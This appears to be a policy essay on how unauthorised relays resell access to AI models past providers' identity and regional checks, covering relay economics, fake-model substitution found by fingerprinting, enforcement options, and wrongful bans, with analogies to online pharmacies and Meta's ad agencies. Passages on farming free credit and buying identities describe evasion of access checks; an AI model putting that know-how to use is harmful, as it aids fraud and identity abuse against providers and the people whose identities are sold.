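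Relays can also sell records of their customers' prompts and the model's answers. These records are valuable for training other models, especially if they show a programmer correcting the AI's work. Several Chinese developers told Qian that relays make their real profit from selling these records and offer cheap access mainly to attract customers. Qian says nobody has verified that relays sell them systematically.

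Prices can still help estimate the cost of getting past a check. Anthropic gives new API accounts $5 of free credit. A relay that charges 10% of the official price can sell that credit for only 50 cents, so farming free credit is profitable only if each account costs less than 50 cents to open. A real person's identity costs more than that. In an earlier black market for accounts with the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, iris scans taken from people in Cambodia and Kenya sold for just under $30. An AI provider could probably end this kind of farming by requiring a live identity check before giving anyone free credit.

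The same check would do much less to stop the resale of subscriptions. Suppose a $200 subscription provides usage that would cost $2,000 through the API. The relay breaks even if it charges 10% of the official price. If it also has to pay $30 for an identity, it breaks even at 11.5%, a price increase its customers would hardly notice.

If the provider detects the account and closes it after three days of a 30-day month, the relay loses the remaining 27 days. Assuming its customers use the subscription evenly, the relay will have paid $230 for $200 worth of usage, and would have to charge 15% more than the official price to break even. Closing accounts quickly can therefore hurt a relay much more than checking identities does, unless the relay paid with somebody else's card.

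Tracking relay prices before and after a provider tightened its checks would be more informative. Lenhard published his figures in June, two months after Anthropic began checking identities, so cheap access was still available. Without comparable data from before April, his figures can't show whether the checks raised prices.

### Genuine models and substitutes

Some relays are cheap because they don't supply the model they advertise. A relay can send a customer's request to an inferior model and put the better model's name on the answer. If this were very common, the discounts would be weak evidence about whether resellers undo the checks, because the customers would not have got past them.

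In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unauthorised resellers whose services appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. They bought access from three of them between September and December 2025 and tested eight models from each of the three, for a total of 24 "endpoints" (an endpoint is one model from one seller).

In their main test, a kind of fingerprinting, the researchers send a fixed set of questions to an endpoint, convert the answers into a point in a mathematical space, and find the known model whose answers lie closest. The endpoint fails if that model isn't the one advertised. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed.

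The method seems fairly reliable. In a trial with endpoints whose true models the researchers knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones and missed 5% of the substitutes. If all 24 endpoints had been honest, it would probably have wrongly flagged about one. But the trial covered only six set-ups, and three resellers are too few to represent a market with thousands of servers.

In four of the eleven failures, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one advertised, so the 46% figure also doesn't mean that nearly half the customers received an inferior substitute. For example, an endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini looked more like the full GPT-5. A dishonest seller has little reason to do that, so the cause may be careless routing or an error in the test. Another four failures involved models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that doesn't exclude Chinese customers.

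The most relevant results for access control are those from the 18 endpoints sold as OpenAI or Google models. Three looked like small Chinese open-weight models, which cost very little to run, and the other 15 looked like some model from the right American company. So the three resellers tested usually did get their customers past OpenAI's and Google's restrictions. The researchers didn't test Claude.

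Customers often received worse service even when the model was genuine. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, yet it correctly answered only about 37% of questions on a medical exam, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers saved money by limiting how long the model could reason before answering.

The researchers found no relationship between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out. One reseller charged the full official price for GPT-5 and apparently supplied a small model called GLM-4-9B. Some of these resellers charged more than the official price, so the steep discounts that Lenhard found are not universal. Higher prices are what one would expect if customers valued a way around the checks.

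Fake models benefit AI providers in one way, because buyers who can't tell a real model from an imitation will pay less for either and may give up on relays altogether. Some resellers have responded by displaying "model verification passed" badges, and independent websites now offer to test relays for customers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI providers could offer a simple verification service. This would protect researchers from false results, but it would also bring honest relays more business by making them easier to trust.

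### What Meta's advertising agencies show

Advertising has resellers too, and Meta's experience in China shows how much depends on the company whose access is resold. The Chinese government blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese businesses can advertise on them to people abroad, and many do through agencies that resell access to Meta's advertising accounts.

In a December 2025 investigation based on internal documents, Reuters reported that Meta earned more than $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024. Meta estimated that about 19% of its Chinese revenue came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned advertising. A special enforcement team cut that share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. Meta said it had always intended the team to be temporary.

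This is encouraging, because it suggests that a gatekeeper that knows its authorised resellers can halve the abuse within months. But Meta had a financial reason to stop cracking down, since the agencies brought in so much money. An AI provider has a similar conflict of interest with a large router or cloud company. The conflict is weaker with relays, because a relay that runs on free credit or stolen cards costs the provider money.

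### What might stop the relays

The simplest remedy for authorised resale is a contract that requires resellers to identify their own customers. The provider would also need to test whether they do, for example by having someone try to open an account under a suspicious name. Such contracts could improve the checks at cloud companies and routers, but they wouldn't stop relays, which already break the providers' terms.

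Test purchases, like those that traced the rogue pharmacies' banks, look more promising there. One distinctive request might expose only one of a relay's accounts, but further requests would expose more. If a relay chooses at random among 200 accounts, the expected share that *n* requests will reveal is

1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ.

That is 63% after 200 requests and 95% after 600. At relay prices, 600 short requests would cost very little. A relay could defend itself by tying each customer to a few accounts. The provider would then have to pose as many customers. Relays might also learn to recognise investigators, as the pharmacies did.

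The effect would probably be weaker on relays than on pharmacies, because a pharmacy could need weeks to find a new bank. The provider would have to keep repeating the process and close accounts before the relay had earned back what it paid for them. Team Cymru has given AI providers the addresses of the relays it found, which should help, but neither Team Cymru nor the providers have said how many accounts this closed.

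Payments to relays are harder to cut off than payments to rogue pharmacies were. Visa could fine a bank that served a rogue pharmacy, but it has no such power over payments in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Chinese law requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Most relays have not, so the authorities could close many of them, though Qian sees little sign that they want to.

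AI providers do control how relays pay them. They could refuse prepaid cards, limit how much a new customer can spend before a payment clears, or give free credit only to customers who have verified their identity. Each would inconvenience some honest customers, particularly those without an ordinary credit card, but together they would make it harder for relays to get the cheap access that makes their discounts possible.

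The US government has mostly threatened the relays' largest customers. Lawfare, a US national security law publication, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese AI companies. The Entity List restricts exports to listed foreign organisations. Sanctions might make a company like Moonshot more cautious, but they wouldn't affect a professor who buys access through WeChat. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the government's plans will frighten even the AI companies.

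Prosecutors could go after the relay operators, but they would first have to identify and catch them. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied, 15 belonged to individuals who did not properly disclose who they were, so their customers may not know who they are buying from either. Operators who live in China are also beyond the reach of American courts, although some of their suppliers and servers are not.

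Four of the 17 resellers had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper, and the researchers found no evidence about why. The blogger gogoduck912 thinks legal pressure from Anthropic is slowly helping to dismantle the market, but small, barely legal businesses often fail without such pressure. Counting closures shows the effect of enforcement only if we also know how many resellers would have closed anyway and how many new ones opened.

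### The case for relays

Many relay customers use the models for ordinary research or programming. Most of the researchers who wrote the 187 papers that used unauthorised resellers work in places such as China, where they can't buy access directly. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Zhang and colleagues decline to treat this as misconduct, noting that official access can be expensive as well as unavailable, and that researchers are under pressure to publish results from the leading models.

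A reader argues in a comment published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that Chinese developers are trapped between their own government's internet controls and the American companies' restrictions. In the reader's view, developers still want access after a ban, so they turn to channels where nobody is accountable and their data is more likely to leak, and the AI provider ends up knowing less about them than if it had sold them access.

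This fairly describes what has happened to ordinary users, but it is a less convincing defence of the relays, which may keep or sell their customers' private work, or give them a fake model. Some Chinese developers warn that relay operators could use the records for fraud or blackmail. The trade also harms people who never use AI. Someone in a poor country who is paid a few dollars to pass an identity check may later find that somebody has used their face to open a bank account or apply for a loan.

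Zhang and colleagues would rather AI providers gave researchers a legitimate alternative, such as academic prices, sponsored access, or support for joint projects in which a co-author in a permitted country runs the requests. This wouldn't help a hobbyist in Beijing, but it could draw many harmless customers away from the relays. The remaining traffic would be easier to police, because companies that copy models hide their requests among everyone else's.

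## Whom do the checks wrongly keep out?

Google's 2010 rule shut out a group of foreign pharmacies. Researchers who bought and tested their drugs found them as genuine as those from the approved American pharmacies, and much cheaper. The evidence about AI is weaker. Some paying customers say they lost their accounts after showing a Russian passport, but Anthropic does not publish how often its identity checks reject honest people.

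### Testing the drugs

For *In Whom We Trust* (2012), Bate, Jin and Mathur ordered five popular brand-name drugs from 79 websites. The drugs were Lipitor (for cholesterol), Celebrex (arthritis), Nexium (acid reflux), Zoloft (depression) and Viagra. They bought them in early 2009 and November 2011, using prescriptions from a doctor who advised the study. Of the 372 orders they paid for, 365 arrived.

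The researchers tested the pills with a handheld Raman spectrometer, which records how a sample scatters laser light. The pattern depends on the sample's chemical makeup, so they compared each pill's pattern with that of the same brand from an American chain pharmacy. They could not test 37 samples because these were sold as generics or came in a different form from the American product.

| | Approved by NABP or LegitScript | Approved only by PharmacyChecker or CIPA | Uncertified |
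|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 8 | 22 | 49 |
| Samples delivered | 78 | 195 | 92 |
| Samples tested | 76 | 177 | 75 |
| Samples that failed | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Price compared with the first group | | 49.2% lower | 54.8% lower |

All eight samples that failed testing were Viagra. Every tested sample of the other four drugs passed, even those from uncertified sites. But uncertified sites were riskier in other ways. All seven missing orders had been placed with them, and they sent 34 packages that didn't identify the sender. Of the 11 uncertified sites that the researchers could match to a delivery, eight had disappeared by February 2012, compared with two of the 22 foreign-certified sites.

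Foreign-certified pharmacies may sometimes sell fakes, even though 177 tests found none. A true failure rate of up to about 1.7% is consistent with that result, and the uncertainty is somewhat larger because many samples came from the same site. The uncertified sites tested were also the easiest to find, so they may not represent the thousands of others.

The two discount figures come from a regression on the logarithm of price. If they are unconverted coefficients, the real discounts are smaller, at about 39% and 42%. Viagra cost about as much at foreign-certified sites as at American ones, so the savings came from the other four drugs.

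### What a blanket ban costs patients

Barring only uncertified pharmacies would have excluded every seller that sent a fake in this study. Google also barred foreign-certified pharmacies, which sent no fakes in the sample but accounted for nearly two-thirds of the lost paid clicks.

People who pay for their own medicine are the most likely to lose from this. Bate and colleagues also surveyed 2,522 people on the mailing list of RxRights, a coalition concerned about American drug prices. About 62% bought prescription drugs online. Of those, 74% used only foreign websites, 93% gave cost as a reason for buying abroad, and 29% said their insurance didn't cover the drug. The mailing list attracts people unhappy about prices, so these percentages would be much lower among Americans in general.

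The FDA replies that the imports are illegal and that nobody in the United States supervises them. The parcels of supposedly Canadian drugs it examined came from 27 countries. It has also found foreign parcels with the wrong active ingredient or none, and genuine drugs with inadequate English labels. A test purchase shows that one batch was genuine, but a regulator can inspect the supply chain and order a recall when a later batch is defective.

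The FDA disputes the savings too. In 2007 it reported that about 45% of the drugs in a sample of foreign parcels had an approved American generic, and that national chains sold about half of those generics for $4. Bate and his co-authors compared brand-name drugs with brand-name drugs, so they didn't measure savings against American generics.

But the FDA usually lets through parcels of up to 90 days' supply for personal use, so patients can buy from foreign-certified pharmacies with little risk of punishment. Google's ban on these pharmacies' ads mainly makes it harder for patients to find out which are safe. A warning label on the ads might have served patients better, though Google could hardly have offered one after forfeiting $500 million for running such ads.

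### PharmacyChecker's lawsuit

PharmacyChecker sued over its own exclusion. Its *Complaint* (2019), filed in a New York federal court, accused NABP, LegitScript and three other organisations of conspiring to suppress its information about cheap foreign pharmacies. American antitrust law lets a company compete hard on its own, but can forbid rivals from agreeing to shut another company out. PharmacyChecker separately accused NABP of false advertising.

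In March 2023, Judge Kenneth Karas rejected the antitrust claim without deciding whether a conspiracy existed. According to Bloomberg Law's *PharmacyChecker.com Loses Antitrust Case on Drug Import Legality* (2023), he found PharmacyChecker's business "completely or almost completely geared towards facilitating illegality", so it had no standing to bring that claim. ASOP Global (2023), one of the defendants, called the lawsuit baseless. The false advertising claim survived, and according to PharmacyChecker's *The Lawsuit to Stop the Conspiracy* (2025), the company was still pursuing it that May.

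The claim against LegitScript went ahead separately in Oregon, where PharmacyChecker has done better. In its *Opinion and Order* (2024), the District of Oregon declined to follow the New York ruling. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in *PharmacyChecker.com LLC v. LegitScript LLC* (2025). The US Supreme Court refused to hear LegitScript's appeal in October 2025, according to Law360's *LegitScript LLC, Petitioner v. PharmacyChecker.com LLC*. LegitScript also filed counterclaims accusing PharmacyChecker of misleading people about the safety and legality of imports. The Oregon court dismissed these in January 2026 but allowed LegitScript to revise them, according to Bona Law (2026), which represents PharmacyChecker.

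PharmacyChecker can therefore continue its case against LegitScript, but it has yet to prove a boycott. PharmacyChecker says the appeals court recognised that its business is legal. But the legal news service MLex quotes the judge as making a narrower point, that a company competing in a legitimate market may sue even if it obtained its business by unlawful means.

AI providers may face similar lawsuits if they pool their lists of banned customers. A shared list would make shell companies less useful, but a customer that one provider listed by mistake could lose access to every leading model. It could then argue that competing providers had agreed to boycott it.

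### Honest businesses that never apply

Certification can also exclude a business that would pass, because applying costs money. At the prices given earlier, three years of NABP's higher accreditation cost about $12,400, or $344 a month. That is about 3 cents an order for a pharmacy with 10,000 orders a month, and $3.44 an order for one with 100. LegitScript costs $7,425 per website over the same period, so a small pharmacy with three sites would pay $22,275.

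Few pharmacies held NABP's certificate when Google began to require it. By February 2012 only 30 did, and 12 of those served only members of particular drug benefit plans. LegitScript, which then approved websites for free and without an application, listed 221 as legitimate and 1,082 more as potentially legitimate. Many of the 221 had little traffic or sold medicines for pets, so the difference between the two lists overstates what patients lost. Still, Google's rule excluded any lawful pharmacy that hadn't paid NABP.

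Applying for ordinary access to AI models costs far less, but the stricter programmes can also keep out legitimate applicants. The one-year registration rule for Anthropic's Red Team Access, for example, can exclude a new security firm however skilled its staff are. OpenAI's biology programmes are for organisations, which leaves out a biologist between jobs. Even for its basic check on organisations, Anthropic asks for a registration number, which an informal group of volunteers building free software doesn't have. They could apply as individuals for some services, but not for these programmes.

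Nobody seems to have counted the people who read the requirements and never apply. They don't appear in a provider's records, which do show the applicants it refused.

### Suspended after showing a passport

In October 2026, several Claude users complained online that Anthropic had suspended them as soon as they uploaded a Russian passport. One was a paying customer living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. The user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic said that its automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" of rule-breaking and that its staff had confirmed the finding. The letter did not specify what he had done. Another user appealed without success.

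Anthropic's rules exclude people in Russia but don't mention citizenship. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the suspensions, and Anthropic had not commented on the complaints. Some people with Chinese passports had passed the ID check, although Anthropic doesn't serve China either.

Another possible explanation is that some of these users were close to a ban before they uploaded anything. Anthropic doesn't check users at random. In April, a spokesperson said that it asked for identity documents in a small number of cases where it saw signs of fraud or abuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026).

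Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic bars employees of companies registered in unsupported countries, wherever those employees live. A Russian programmer in Georgia who works remotely for a Moscow company is therefore breaking the rules, but a Russian neighbour who works for a Georgian company is not. Both have Russian passports, so if Anthropic treated the passport as a sign of a Russian employer, it would wrongly exclude the neighbour.

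Anthropic's rules exclude many harmless people even when applied correctly. Users inside Russia began reporting blocked accounts on October 1, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). One said he had been paying $200 a month for more than a year. Anthropic's concern about what governments can force local companies to do is a serious reason for a rule about companies, but a weaker reason to refuse a student who wants help with chemistry homework. However, a provider can't easily tell that student from someone who only claims to be one.

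### Keeping copies of people's passports

Identity checks also put the honest customers who pass them at risk. If someone steals a customer's passport scan and selfie, they may be useful to a fraudster for years, whereas the customer can change a stolen password in a minute.

Anthropic tries to limit the danger by having its verification company, Persona, hold the images. Anthropic says it doesn't copy them to its systems, though it can view them through Persona when reviewing an appeal. It also says it doesn't train models on them or share them for marketing. But it may have to disclose them in response to a valid legal demand. That could matter a great deal to a journalist or political exile who has discussed sensitive work with the model, because the verification record connects the account to a legal name.

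Keeping the images for less time would reduce the harm from a leak, but would also make it harder to review an appeal or recognise a banned customer who returns. Anthropic decides how long to keep them, and its help page doesn't give a number of days. A provider could delete the images after a short appeal period and keep only a coded record of the document number, which would be enough to detect reuse of the same passport.

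### How many refusals are mistakes

Customers who fail Anthropic's identity check can retry several times, use another document or ask for help through a form. Banned customers can appeal through a separate form, but they must log in to the banned account to use it, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. They can also export their data.

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from Anthropic (2026), and those for the previous six months come from an earlier version of the same page.

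| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The last row covers only bans that were appealed, so it isn't the error rate for all bans. Most people who lost their accounts didn't appeal, and some of them may have been innocent. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the ones that people did appeal, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans in the first half of 2026 instead of 42,000. The real number is probably much lower than 1.2 million, since a fraudster who loses one of a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal. Still, the rise from 3.3% to 10.6% suggests that Anthropic was making more mistakes as it banned more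 accounts, although it may just have become more willing to correct them.

These figures also combine every kind of ban, so they do not show how many people Anthropic refused because of an identity check, or how many of those it later readmitted. OpenAI does not seem to publish a comparable error rate for its identity checks. It has admitted to individual mistakes. On June 5, 2026, it wrongly suspended some users and restored their access within about three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). Those suspensions did not result from an identity check, and the notice does not say how many people they affected.

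### Why a good check can refuse mostly harmless people

Suppose 10,000 customers apply to an AI provider and 1% of them, or 100, are bad. The provider's check catches 90% of the bad applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless ones.

- It refuses 90 of the 100 bad applicants.
- It also refuses 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

The check refuses 5.5 harmless applicants for each bad one, even though it is right about 95% of the people it examines. Harmless applicants outnumber bad ones by so much that refusing a small share of them produces more refusals than catching most of the bad ones.

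In general, if *b* is the share of applicants who are bad, *c* the share of those the check catches, and *f* the share of harmless applicants it refuses, the number of harmless people refused for each bad one is

*f*(1 − *b*) / (*c* × *b*).

The result depends heavily on *b*, the share of applicants who are bad. If one applicant in 1,000 is bad, the check refuses about 56 harmless applicants for each bad one it refuses, but if one in ten is bad, it refuses one harmless applicant for every two bad ones.

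Nobody knows the value of *b*. The closest public figure is Anthropic's estimate of how much revenue came from customers who broke its rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that estimate as 5% to 7% for the first nine months of 2026. If 6% of applicants were bad, the check would refuse about 0.9 harmless people for each bad one. But the share of revenue can be very different from the share of applicants, because one large relay may spend as much as thousands of ordinary customers. Some of the rule-breakers may also be harmless people in countries where Anthropic doesn't allow access.

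Now suppose the provider checks only customers who want a dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in other people's software. Of the 10,000 applicants, 600 ask for one, including 60 of the 100 bad applicants.

| | Check everyone | Check only the riskiest use |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants checked | 10,000 | 600 |
| Bad applicants refused | 90 | 54 |
| Harmless applicants refused | 495 | 27 |
| Harmless refused for each bad one | 5.5 | 0.5 |

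The narrower check refuses 95% fewer harmless people and requires 9,400 fewer passports, while still stopping 60% as many bad applicants. But the other 40 bad applicants get ordinary access without any check, so the provider has to catch them through monitoring.

The ratio improves only because the dangerous ability attracts a higher share of bad applicants, 10% instead of 1%. If only six of the 600 had been bad, the ratio would still have been 5.5. Checking a random tenth of customers, or everyone who spends above a set amount, would therefore inconvenience fewer people without making the refusals more accurate.

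A good appeal process can help too. If it readmitted 80% of the 495 harmless people and 10% of the 90 bad ones, 99 harmless people and 81 bad ones would stay out, and the ratio of harmless to bad people kept out would fall from 5.5 to 1.2. But this works only if nearly all the harmless people appeal. At Anthropic, the number of appeals was about 3.5% of the number of bans, though honest customers surely appeal more often than that. A provider could avoid relying on appeals by having a person review every refusal before it takes effect, which is much less work with 81 refusals than with 585.
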